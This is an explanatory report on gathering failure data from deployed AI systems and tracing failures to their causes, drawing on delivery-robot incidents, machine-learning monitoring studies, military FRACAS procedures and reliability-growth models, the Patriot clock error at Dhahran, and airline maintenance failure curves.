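# Collecting failure data from deployed AI systems and tracing failures to their causes

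## What must be known to trace a field failure to its cause

Field failure data are records of what goes wrong with a system in ordinary use. Makers of aircraft, weapons and industrial machinery have collected them for decades to learn what broke, why, and whether the repair held. Developers and operators of AI systems need them too, because a system that passed its tests can get worse later even if nobody changes it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the way real use varies. Failures in the field are fairly easy to count, but finding their causes takes much more information.

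An imaginary fleet of delivery robots illustrates the difficulty. Each robot carries food along the pavement and has a camera and an obstacle detector, a model trained on labelled street pictures to mark whatever the robot must stop for or steer around. To measure the detector's accuracy, reviewers mark every obstacle in a sample of recorded video. The detector missed 3.6% of the obstacles they marked in the launch month and 9.5% a year later.

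The operator can think of several reasons. The robots work at night more than they used to. Their lenses have collected a year of grit and scratches. New kinds of obstacle have appeared, such as a rental scooter released after the developer gathered the training images. Seven months in, the company sent a software update to the whole fleet. The reviewers have also changed how they choose video. At launch they drew it at random, but now they mostly watch stretches that somebody complained about, where misses were always more common. This change would raise the measured figure even if the detector were as good as before. Any or all of these reasons could be true, and fixing one problem would not fix the others.

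### The terms, with the robots as the example

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, define reliability in terms of failure, time and environment. A *failure* is an event in which a system does not perform its intended function under its stated conditions of use. If the detector misses a bollard on a dry pavement at noon, that is a failure. Popular Science describes two viral videos, one of a delivery robot submerged in flood water in Los Angeles and one of a robot churning its wheels in snow. Whether either event was a failure depends on whether the company had declared its robots fit for those conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

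A *failure report* records one failure, along with the system's version, the conditions, the time in use and the consequences. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Dividing the number of failures by exposure gives a failure rate. For the robots, exposure might be kilometres driven or obstacles met. Hong and colleagues suggest miles for automated vehicles and the number of calls for an algorithm, since a program has no chance to fail while idle.

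The *environment* is everything outside the system that affects its performance, such as darkness, rain, pedestrians and parked scooters. Two kinds of age also matter. *Operating age* is how long a physical part or a running program has been in use, so a lens fitted at launch is now twelve months old. *Model age* is the time since the end of the period the training data covers. If the developer stopped gathering pictures eight months before launch, the model was eight months old at launch and is twenty months old now. Replacing the lens resets its operating age but doesn't change the model age.

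Let X be the scene in front of the robot and Y the correct answer, obstacle or no obstacle. *Covariate shift* is a change in how often different kinds of input occur, while the relation of input to correct answer stays the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines this formally as a change in P(X) but not in P(Y|X). More night work is a covariate shift, since dark scenes become more frequent but a bollard in the dark is still an obstacle. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if the city replaces flexible plastic posts, which a robot may safely push past, with steel posts that look identical, the correct answer for the same scene changes from no obstacle to obstacle.

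A *data pipeline fault* is an error in how the world is recorded or passed to the model, while the world is unchanged. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, write X* for the recorded input, so the fault is a change in P(X*|X). Examples include a scratched lens and an update that compresses pictures too heavily before they reach the detector.

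Such a fault can look like concept drift. The main example in the 2026 paper is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When a step that combines two data tables fails, some active listeners are recorded as having zero activity. These listeners are no more likely to leave than before, so recorded zero activity now goes with a lower risk of leaving than it used to. The relation between recorded input and outcome has changed, although the listeners have not. Similarly, a worn lens may make a thin post look like the kind of grey smear that used to mean empty pavement.

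*Label delay* is the time between a model's prediction and the discovery of whether it was right. When a robot fails to detect an obstacle, a collision reveals the error immediately, but if the robot happens to roll past, the error is found only when a reviewer watches the video some weeks later, or never.

### Why more reports need not mean more failures

Failure reports can increase while the failure rate falls. If another fleet received 20 reports in January and 60 in December, but drove 10,000 kilometres in January and 40,000 in December, its rate fell from 2 reports per 1,000 kilometres to 1.5. Such growth is common in the business. The fleet of Serve Robotics, an American delivery company, grew from about 100 robots to roughly 2,000 in a year, according to Jacobs in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*. If each robot drives as far and fails as often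 as before, the number of failures rises twentyfold while reliability stays the same.

In Chicago, a delivery robot from Serve and one from its rival Coco Robotics each shattered a bus shelter within a week. "Two in seven days is not great," an alderman said in The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Coco answered that it was the first such collision in more than one million miles of deliveries. The alderman counted collisions by both companies, but Coco gave mileage only for its own robots and didn't separate out Chicago, so nobody can calculate a rate for the city from the two statements.

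The number of complaints also depends on how people can report incidents. Chicago now has a category for robot complaints on 311, its non-emergency service line, and making it easier to complain will produce more complaints from the same number of incidents. Before that, a petition to pause the robots had gathered over 350 incident reports by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Those reports presumably came from people who were looking for somewhere to object. CBS News found that most of the complaints came from the North Side. That may have little to do with the North Side's pavements, because Serve had launched its robots across much of the city's North and West sides, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

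Reports like these are still useful. The most common theme was robots blocking the way, which is worth knowing regardless of how the reports were collected. Pan and colleagues likewise use incident accounts that lack an exposure figure to classify causes, but not to calculate rates.

Dividing failures by exposure corrects for the amount of use but not the kind of use. The imaginary fleet's 3.6% and 9.5% are already rates per obstacle met, yet the rise is still unexplained. To learn whether night work explains it, an operator needs separate counts of the obstacles met by night and by day in both periods.

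### From the event to the fix

Someone has to notice the failure, record it, trace it to a cause, correct the cause, and check that the correction worked. Information can be lost at each step, and later steps seldom recover it.

Failures are harder to notice in AI systems than in most machines, because a model that gives a wrong answer usually keeps running. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce and other industries. One team had taken a few months to discover that a filter in its pipeline was discarding a quarter of its data. Another practitioner said that colleagues served as the team's monitoring tool by getting in touch when an output looked odd. When nobody notices failures, the recorded count stays low and the system appears reliable.

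When people notice a failure without recording it properly, it can still be counted, but nobody can later sort it by version or weather. Sometimes a record exists, but the people who need it don't have it. Avride's robots carry a QR code and a phone number for complaints, yet the company told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had no publicly available data on the number of incidents or complaints. Rao and colleagues describe a similar gap with AI models, where the company that builds a model learns how it behaves in the field only if the company using it monitors it and passes the information back.

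If a failure is traced to the wrong cause, the operator pays for a repair and the failures continue. Good records alone do not prevent this. Teams in the focus groups tracked their software versions, but none automatically matched version changes to sudden changes in the model's output. One team took two weeks to trace a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in its source data intake. It must also be clear who is responsible. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what anyone was supposed to do after an anomaly was found, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) advises organisations to decide who is accountable for diagnosing the cause and restoring performance.

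Checking that a correction worked is the easiest step to skip. After the Chicago crash, Serve's chief executive said the company had begun to make its robots behave differently near bus shelters. The change is sensible, but it is very slow to test because such crashes are rare. Suppose a fleet has one shelter crash per million miles, roughly Coco's record, and crashes occur independently at a constant rate. Even if a change did nothing, the fleet would have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of driving the next million miles without a crash. It would need about three million crash-free miles before that chance fell to 5%. The military procedure FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system) guards against early optimism by keeping each failure open until someone has shown that the fix works.

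### Detecting a change, estimating its effect, finding its cause

Monitoring software for AI systems is mostly good at detecting changes in inputs. It compares recent inputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ, for instance when an obstacle detector's pictures are darker this month than last year. The alarm doesn't show how many more obstacles the detector misses as a result, which may be none if it works well in the dark. It also doesn't show why the pictures are darker. The sun may be setting earlier, or the lenses may be dirty.

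Leest and colleagues' 2026 paper shows that the most conspicuous fault is not always the most harmful. They ran a model on twelve weeks of real data from a streaming service and planted faults whose effects they could measure. The correct labels arrived only after 37 days, a typical delay. In week 6, a join between tables failed for a substantial share of the records. Any alarm would have caught this, but repairing it would have helped very little. A less conspicuous change in how the system coded payment methods did more harm. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply just as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The planted faults did not cause the drop, and the researchers could not establish what did. Because the faults were artificial, the experiment does not show how often the size of an alarm fails to match the harm in practice.

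Often the effect of a failure can't be settled before looking for its cause, because a method for estimating the effect without fresh labels has to assume something about the cause. One standard method gives more weight to old, labelled cases that resemble the new inputs, which assumes that the population has changed but the way data is recorded has not. In a simulation where listeners really had become less active, the method misjudged the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by 0.01. When a failed data join only made them look less active, the error was 0.16. Assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of 0.09.

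More data of the same kind may not help. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, nobody can distinguish covariate shift from a change in class proportions using the data alone. For the robots, a change in class proportions would mean that obstacles had become more common while each class looked the same as before.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports that engineers who face an anomaly may struggle to tell an upstream fault from outdated inputs, a worsening model or a real change in the population. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, found that software does much of the observing and alerting, while people still do much of the investigation. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or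 tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine had tested theirs in live production. Claims that a product can find root causes automatically therefore deserve some caution.

### What a report must contain to identify a cause

To trace a detected loss to its cause, an investigator needs the software and model versions, the conditions at the time, the relevant ages, the exposure, and a comparison group. The first three belong in every failure report. Exposure has to come from routine logs, which also cover the uneventful hours. A comparison group is a set of robots or recordings that resembles the failing ones in everything except the suspected cause. For the imaginary fleet, the comparisons would look like this:

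| Suspected cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| More night work | Miss rates by day and by night, now and at launch. If neither has risen, the change of mix explains the loss |
| Worn lenses | Robots with new lenses against robots with old ones, on the same routes, at the same hours, with the same software |
| New kinds of obstacle | The miss rate now and at launch for kinds of obstacle that were already common at launch |
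| Software update | The old and the new version, run on the same stored video |
| Changed choice of video | A random sample of today's video against the random sample from launch |

Pan and colleagues want the log of an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools) to link mostly the same items: the task, the exact configuration, the exposure, the outcome, its severity, and any corrective action.

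Even perfect reports may not be enough to identify the cause. If every robot started work on the same day with the same model, then lens age, model age and calendar date all advance together, and no number of reports can separate their effects. The operator has to vary one of them deliberately, for example by fitting new lenses to twenty randomly chosen robots. The update raises the same problem because it went to every robot at once, leaving none on the old version for comparison.

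For this reason, some teams in the focus groups keep a control group, a part of their traffic for which they compute predictions but don't act on them. Others couldn't, because not acting on the predictions would have broken regulations or cost too much. A robot operator may also be reluctant to keep using a detector that seems worse on the street. Replaying stored video avoids that risk, but the video doesn't show where the robot would have gone with the other version.

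Causes can also combine. Scratches on a lens might do no harm by day but a great deal at night, when headlights flare across them. Part of the rise from 3.6% to 9.5% would then come from the scratches and the night work together, and statistical methods that divide the rise among its causes need a rule for splitting that part.

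## Military failure reporting, from the 1950s to the 1990s

American forces had unreliable electronics at the end of the Second World War. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* records that 60% of the airborne equipment sent to the Far East arrived damaged, and that half of the equipment and spares in storage went bad before they could be used. A bomber's electronics ran for at most 20 hours before a failure. Vacuum tubes, which did the work transistors do today, were a particular problem, and in 1947 the company Aeronautical Radio and Cornell University studied failures in more than 100,000 of them. The Department of Defense set up a committee on reliability in 1950 and made it permanent in 1952. By 1956, *Reliability Factors Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, 1956) already listed half a dozen military studies and advisory groups.

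Complexity made the problem worse. If a set works only when all its parts work, and the parts fail independently, its chance of surviving a mission is the product of the parts' chances: R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces this formula, often called Lusser's law, to the German V-1 missile team. If a radar has 400 tubes, each with a 99.9% chance of lasting the mission, the radar has only a 67% chance. With tubes that fail a tenth as often, its chance rises to 96%. To make that improvement, engineers had to know which tubes were failing and why.

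One use for the accumulated records was to predict how often a new design would fail. The Reliability Analysis Center was a Defense Department service that pooled failure data from laboratories, manufacturers and users. *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards*, which the Center published in 1992, explains how the military handbook for such predictions worked. An engineer looked up a base failure rate for each part and multiplied it by factors for quality, environment and so on. In the primer's example, a resistor has a base rate of 0.0012 failures per million hours. The environment factor is 3 in the crew compartment of a cargo aircraft, which gives 0.0036, and 490 for equipment fired from a cannon.

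The tables listed failure rates on the assumption that nearly every part fails at a constant rate throughout its life. Later work on wear-out curves would test this assumption. The tables also described only average parts, so when a particular radar failed, engineers needed a way to follow that failure until it was resolved.

### One failure from report to close-out

In July 1985 the Navy set out a procedure for a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) in MIL-STD-2155, a standard with five pages and a short appendix. The handbook MIL-HDBK-2155, *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995), replaced it in December 1995. The handbook's section headings follow the same steps, and it remained current under a validation notice issued in July 2019.

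Suppose that the Navy is buying a new radar, and that the display of the fourteenth development set goes blank during a test at −20 °C. The technician begins by writing a report. According to the Reliability Analysis Center, it must identify the failed item and give the symptoms, the test conditions, the item's operating time and any indication from the built-in test, by which the equipment checks itself. MIL-HDBK-2155 asks for the same, plus information on the repair and the time it took. A more detailed format, the *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report*, goes down to the serial number and date code of the single part. For the radar, the main entries might be these:

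| Field | Entry for the radar | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Item and serial numbers | Radar set 14, power supply 231 | To find other units from the same batch |
| Symptom | Display went blank | To recognise the same failure elsewhere |
| Test and conditions | Cold test, −20 °C | To reproduce the failure |
| Built-in test indication | Low voltage | To choose which unit to suspect |
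| Total operating time | 312 hours | To calculate rates and notice effects of age |
| Independent or dependent | Independent | To separate a first failure from damage that followed from it |
| Disposition of failed item | Tagged and held | To preserve the evidence |

Next, someone must verify the failure by reproducing it or by finding physical evidence, such as damaged hardware or the residue of a leak. The technician chills the set, and the display goes blank again. Since the built-in test reported low voltage, she replaces the power supply, and the set works. This doesn't prove that the supply was faulty, because she may have reseated a loose connector while swapping it. The Reliability Analysis Center therefore wants the failure verified again each time the technician narrows the search to a smaller assembly. She cools the supply by itself on a bench, and its voltage drops.

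In the meantime, nobody may throw the supply away or open it casually. The Center calls early disposal of failed equipment a major risk because relevant data are lost with it.

The analysis can use electrical and chemical tests, X-rays, dissection, a microscope or any other method needed to find the root cause. An X-ray of the radar's power supply shows a cracked solder joint, which opens when the metal contracts in the cold. An engineer then searches the earlier reports and finds two more blank displays, both in sets whose power supplies came from the same production batch. Rough handling of set 14 now looks unlikely, and the soldering process becomes the most likely cause. The engineer could connect the three failures only because all three reports included serial numbers.

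Extremely expensive or complex systems may also have a failure review board, which oversees the whole process and gives management more control over it, but few programmes need one. Any large programme produces more reports than its managers can read, so the Reliability Analysis Center suggests a monthly list of the ten most significant failures and the status of each fix. In the *Failure Summary and Analysis Report*, another contract document, the contractor is to provide a running table of all failures, arranged by subsystem, with the latest ones marked.

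Corrective action may mean a new design, a different material, a change in manufacturing or a lower load on the part. Here the contractor changes its soldering method. A contractor that decides to change nothing has to write down its reasons.

In the primer's flow chart, the contractor first builds the fix into development equipment and tests it there. If the fix works, it goes into the production sets, and if not, the engineers return to the problem. Showing that the fix works is quick for the radar, because the engineers know how to provoke the failure and can repeat the cold test. It takes far longer for failures like the delivery robots' bus-shelter crashes, which nobody can reproduce on demand.

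The last step is to close the report, and the rules differ on when that may happen. The Reliability Analysis Center's primer allows a report to close once the responsible people formally agree that the corrective action is sound and a plan for carrying it out exists. Taken literally, that allows a report to close before anyone has fixed any production radars. The primer also calls for the closed report to state how effective the action was, and it provides for reopening the report if the failure comes back. *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, a practice from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is stricter, requiring that the fix be in place and that the item have passed the test it originally failed.

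The Laboratory also has independent reliability specialists approve the closure, so that the engineers who designed the item don't judge their own repair. In the primer's version, a report can close without corrective action if the quality engineer and the project engineer agree and their managers concur. That decision depends mainly on how thorough the investigation was. Some rule of this kind is necessary because some causes are never found. The Aerospace Corporation (2011), which advises American space programmes, calls a conclusive root cause the desired outcome of an investigation, but its guidance for review boards also covers failures for which nobody finds one.

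At close-out somebody also labels the failure relevant or nonrelevant, and chargeable or nonchargeable. Roughly, a relevant failure counts in the reliability figures, and a chargeable one counts against the contractor. These labels matter to anyone who later reuses the data, because a contractor with a reliability target has a reason to argue that the technician mishandled set 14. If it wins, the failure drops out of the calculation even though the display did go blank.

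All of this suits a test laboratory better than a ship or an airfield. MIL-HDBK-2155 lists operation among the activities it covers, but says it applies primarily to two development phases. In those phases, engineers have the failed equipment in front of them and know what temperature it was at when it failed.

### Measuring whether the fixes are working

The mean time between failures is the usual measure of whether the radar as a whole is improving, since closing individual reports doesn't show this. It is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. The Department of Defense gives the example of twenty sets that ran for 773 hours each and had ten failures in total, all repaired. Their mean time between failures was 20 × 773 / 10 = 1,546 hours.

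A single average describes failures well only if the failure rate is constant. To check this, the same handbook recommends plotting cumulative failures against cumulative operating time and seeing whether the points lie close to a straight line. The rate was far from constant in its figures for 1,000 B-52 bomber missions. The aircraft failed within the first two hours in 222 missions, in the next two hours in 45, and between the 22nd and 24th hours in only three. An average over the 24 hours would greatly understate the risk just after take-off.

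In a development programme the failure rate ought to change, because engineers keep removing causes of failure. This fall in the rate is *reliability growth*. In the early 1960s J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the cumulative failure rates of several kinds of equipment against their cumulative operating hours, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell roughly on straight lines. Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this regularity into a statistical model in the 1970s. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time t is

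N(t) = λt^β

where λ sets the scale and β the shape. If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If it is below 1, the gaps between them tend to lengthen and the system is improving, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1), and the current mean time between failures is 1 divided by that rate.

Take a test that lasts T = 1,000 hours, with failures at 20, 90, 200, 420 and 800 hours and a fix after each. The standard (maximum-likelihood) estimate of β is the number of failures divided by the sum of ln(T/t) over the failure times:

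β = 5 / (3.91 + 2.41 + 1.61 + 0.87 + 0.22) = 5 / 9.02 ≈ 0.55

Setting N(1,000) equal to the five failures observed gives the scale λ = 5 / 1,000^0.554 ≈ 0.109. The failure rate at the end of the test is 5 × 0.554 / 1,000, or about 0.00277 per hour, so the current mean time between failures is about 361 hours. A simple average over the whole test would give 1,000 / 5 = 200 hours, because it mixes the early, faulty design with the later, corrected one. The model predicts about 2.3 failures in the next 1,000 hours if engineers keep finding and fixing faults as before.

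Five failures are very few to base this on, though. A 90% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.22 to 1.01, so it just includes 1, which would mean the radar did not improve at all. A system with a constant failure rate would produce failures bunched at least this strongly towards the start in about one test out of twenty. A common correction for small samples lowers β to 0.44, which raises the estimate of the current mean time between failures by a quarter, to about 451 hours.

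The calculation also rests on assumptions about the test. Failures in separate stretches of time must be independent of one another, and the failure rate must follow a smooth power curve. The contractor should install fixes as the test proceeds. If they all go in at hour 1,000, the rate will drop in one step that the curve can't represent. Test conditions must also stay comparable. If the first 400 hours took place in a cold chamber and the rest at room temperature, the gaps between failures could lengthen for that reason alone, and the model would show reliability growth even though nobody had improved the radar.

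In its 2015 report on reliability growth in defence systems, a panel of the US National Academies was wary of these models. One objection was that they treat time on test as the driver of improvement, when a system improves only when people find its design flaws and correct them well. The panel considered the models more useful for tracking progress than for forecasting far beyond the data. It was also concerned that systems tend to do worse in operational tests, with ordinary military users and realistic conditions, than their development test results would suggest. A growth curve fitted to development test data cannot be used to predict that drop, because the drop comes from a change of environment.

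The criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic of the 1,000-hour test, but it means a programme manager can conclude only that the radar was probably improving under those test conditions. The manager would need records from use at sea to determine whether the radar will run for 361 hours between failures there.

### Why field records mislead

Once equipment is in service, most failure data come from maintenance records, which technicians fill in mainly to get the equipment back to work. Some failures are never reported. A crew that fixes a blank display by switching the radar off and on, for example, may not think the failure worth recording. In the handbook's example of twenty sets, ten failures gave a mean time between failures of 1,546 hours. If the crews had fixed ten more failures without reporting them, the true figure would have been 773 hours.

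Under-reporting distorts the trend in failures only if its rate changes over time. Crews may report every fault in a new radar, then tire of the forms after some months. The recorded gaps between failures then lengthen, the estimate of β falls below 1, and the records show reliability growth that never happened. Conversely, the failure rate can appear to jump when a commander demands better reporting.

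Some faults appear in use but not on the workbench. They are common enough that *MIL-STD-2165*, a military standard on designing electronics so that faults are easy to detect and locate, lists the abbreviation CND, for "cannot duplicate". If the technician had tested the radar's power supply at room temperature, the cracked joint would have stayed closed and the supply would have passed. She would have marked it CND and returned it to the stores, and it would have failed again in another radar when it got cold.

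A CND entry can have several causes. The technician on board may have removed the wrong unit, or the built-in test may have raised a false alarm, in which case the unit on the bench is sound. The fault may also appear only under conditions the bench lacks, such as cold, vibration, a particular piece of connected equipment or many hours of uninterrupted running. If analysts discard all CND entries as false alarms, they lose real failures, mainly those that depend on the environment. Serial numbers help analysts identify these failures. One CND entry for a power supply shows very little, but if the same supply comes back four times from three different ships, the fault is probably in the supply.

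The verification step in FRACAS makes this dilemma worse. To keep engineers from investigating failures that never occurred, the step calls for them to reproduce the failure or find physical evidence of it. They often can't do either when the fault is intermittent.

Some complete records are still wrong because people code repairs by habit. Maintenance forms commonly require a code from a fixed list, and the *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report* likewise takes the type of failure from a list of keywords. A fixed list makes thousands of reports easy to count, but it also tempts technicians to enter the code that usually fits, or the first one the system accepts. If power supplies have often been the cause, the next blank display may be recorded as a power supply failure too, especially if replacing the supply happened to fix it. The codes will then look like strong evidence of bad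 power supplies, even though some of them reflect what technicians expected.

A repair code also records the part somebody replaced, which may not be the part that failed. In the laboratory, the bench test of the removed supply catches the difference. In the field, the removed part may go to a distant depot, and its test result may never reach the original failure record. MIL-HDBK-2155 requires someone to verify every report for accuracy, but a reviewer with only the form can check little more than whether it is complete and plausible.

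### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the strike also wounded 97 people, and the Patriot air-defence system there fired no missile. The Army had known for two weeks about the fault responsible. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reconstructs what happened during those two weeks.

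After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, it has to scan for the object again a moment later to confirm what it is. The computer predicts the object's next position from its velocity and the time of the last detection. It then sets a *range gate* around that position and ignores everything outside the gate. If the radar detects the object inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and can engage it.

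The computer kept time by counting tenths of a second since its last restart, in whole numbers. For the prediction it had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part, and its registers held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Cut off after 23 binary places, it comes out too small by about 0.000000095. There are 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour, so the clock falls behind by 0.0034 seconds for each hour of running, which matches GAO's table:

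| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances correspond to a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) that GAO gives for a Scud. GAO doesn't explain the discrepancy. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would still be about 575 metres.

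The system's designers had not expected it to run for so long. They had built it for Europe, to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel it stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles more than twice as fast. Both changes made the error more serious, because the gate shifts further as the target's speed and the time since restart increase.

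The first useful evidence came from Israel. The Patriot had no internal data recorder, and American commanders chose not to use external ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received their data on 11 February. In those data, the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running.

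Since the shift grows in proportion to time, a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after twenty, and project officials told GAO that at 50% a Patriot can no longer track a Scud. The Army did not make this calculation before the attack. Its officials believed that the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and changed the software to compensate. The new version was ready on 16 February, five days after the data arrived.

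On 21 February the office warned Patriot users in a message that very long run times could shift the range gate, and told them a software change was on its way. The message didn't define "very long". Officials presumed that no one would run a battery long enough for it to stop tracking targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

When the Scud arrived, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours, five times the limit that the Israeli data implied. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

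The Army did well by the usual standards of failure analysis, with a correct diagnosis and a working correction within five days. But the crews at Dhahran had not received the correction, and no one had told them how many hours they could run the system before they needed to restart it. Restarting a Patriot takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken each battery less than five minutes a day and kept the shift at or below 20%. The office could have included that order in its message of 21 February, four days before the attack. A restart would have removed the error that kept the battery from tracking the Scud, though it would not have guaranteed a hit.

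To write that order, the office needed to know the twenty-hour limit, which it could have calculated from data it already had, and how long American batteries were actually running. Officials made an assumption about the running times, though the crews could have told them. The Israeli report covered the symptom and the operating time well, but the office didn't know how long everyone else's batteries were running. Without that information, it could not see that a fault it thought was peculiar to the Israelis also threatened its own units.

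Engineers in Huntsville could do little to speed up distribution. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least an hour or two. This delay is a reason to send an interim instruction first, since a message can arrive days before a tape. It also makes the rule for closing a report more important. The Reliability Analysis Center's test for close-out required a sound correction and a plan to carry it out. Under that test, the Army could have closed a report on the clock error by about 16 February, while the battery at Dhahran was still running the old program. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's rule would have kept the report open until the fix was in place.

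*Software ageing* is the general name for failures that become more likely as a program runs. They happen because something accumulates, such as rounding error, memory that the program reserves and never releases, or files that slowly fill a disk. A restart clears most of this away, so operators of long-running systems often schedule restarts. The relevant operating age is therefore the time since the last restart. A Patriot with thousands of hours of service would have had a nearly accurate clock if it had been restarted that morning.

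This makes such faults easy to miss in testing and hard to reproduce afterwards. A technician who switched on Alpha Battery's computer to investigate would have reset the clock and found almost nothing wrong, so the fault would have been a "cannot duplicate" case. A reliability test could have logged 1,000 hours without losing a target to this error if the system ran in eight-hour shifts and was switched off every evening. GAO reports that after the war the Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot to look for other problems that appear only after long periods of continuous operation.

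## Separating wear from operating conditions in aircraft and industrial equipment, 1960s onward

Airlines once assumed that every component wears out with use, so they removed each one after a fixed number of hours, overhauled it and set its hour count back to zero. The overhaul was meant to clear accumulated wear, much as restarting a Patriot cleared an error that had grown with running time. In 1961 a committee of airline staff and officials from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, cast doubt on this assumption, concluding that reliability and the control of overhaul times "are not necessarily directly associated topics". Tim Allen, an analyst for the US Navy's submarine maintenance planners, quotes the committee in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*.

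According to NAVSEA's *RCM Handbook*, a manual from the Navy's ship engineering command, United Airlines returned engines to service after minimal repair, and some with sound internal parts proved less reliable than others with worn ones. Its engineers then borrowed a technique from life insurance. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a book United produced for the Defense Department, Nowlan and Heap (1978) sorted the airline's components by how their risk of failure changed with age.

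### Six curves

Actuaries calculate the risk of death at each age by dividing the deaths at that age by the number of people who reached it. United did the same with aircraft parts. Suppose 200 pumps reach 1,000 hours and 10 fail before 1,100, while 60 reach 2,000 hours and 3 fail before 2,100. The risk is 5% at both ages. This risk is called the *conditional probability of failure*, the chance that a unit that has survived so far will fail in the next stretch of use.

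United's curves of this probability against age fell into six patterns. The Navy handbook lists the share of United's 139 items that followed each pattern, alongside the shares from three other studies. Of those three, Broberg (1973) also covered aircraft, and one from the early 1980s covered Navy surface ships.

| Curve | Risk of failure as the item ages | United | Broberg, 1973 | Navy ships, early 1980s | Study of 1993 |
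|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High when new, then low, then rising sharply (the "bathtub") | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| B | Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% | 1% | 17% | – |
| C | Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% | – |
| D | Low when new, then quickly reaching a constant level | 7% | 11% | 6% | – |
| E | Constant | 14% | 15% | 42% | 60% |
| F | High when new, then constant or rising very slowly | 68% | 66% | 29% | 33% |

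Curves D, E and F, which have no wear-out period, described 89% of United's items. Only 6% had a distinct age at which wear-out began. For most items, an overhaul at a fixed age could not help, and it could do harm because an overhauled item on curve F returns to the high failure risk of early life.

Nowlan and Heap found wear-out mostly in simple items, such as tyres, brake pads and the cylinders of piston engines. A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failure-rate curve is fairly flat unless one type of failure dominates. The curve for a whole engine can therefore be flat even if nearly every part of it wears.

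The shares count kinds of item, so a wear-out item that fails often has the same weight as one with a flat curve that hardly ever fails. NAVSEA warns against concluding that items on curves D, E and F never wear out, because many may have left service for restoration or an upgrade before they showed any wear. If an airline replaces its valves at 3,000 hours, it has no records of valves at 5,000. Maintenance consultants Ron Moore and Doug Plucknette point out on Reliabilityweb that the curves also lack a time scale. Their rough guess is that the risky early period might last a day for an electronic instrument and a year for a transformer. They add that bad installation can change the pattern, for instance when misalignment overloads a bearing and makes it appear to age steadily.

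Few companies could have repeated the study, because Nowlan and Heap had large fleets of nearly identical aircraft and excellent records of parts and repairs, which GlobalSpec's *RCM Guidebook* calls rare outside aerospace.

Allen's group managed this for 52 types of submarine component and got a different result. Allen reports on Reliabilityweb that 71% settled into a constant failure rate, 12% wore out at an identifiable age and 17% had a steadily rising failure rate. Only 8% had a high early failure rate. Part of the difference from aircraft is probably real, since seawater corrodes metal. But submarines go through a trial period before the Navy's database starts recording their failures, so many early failures never enter the data.

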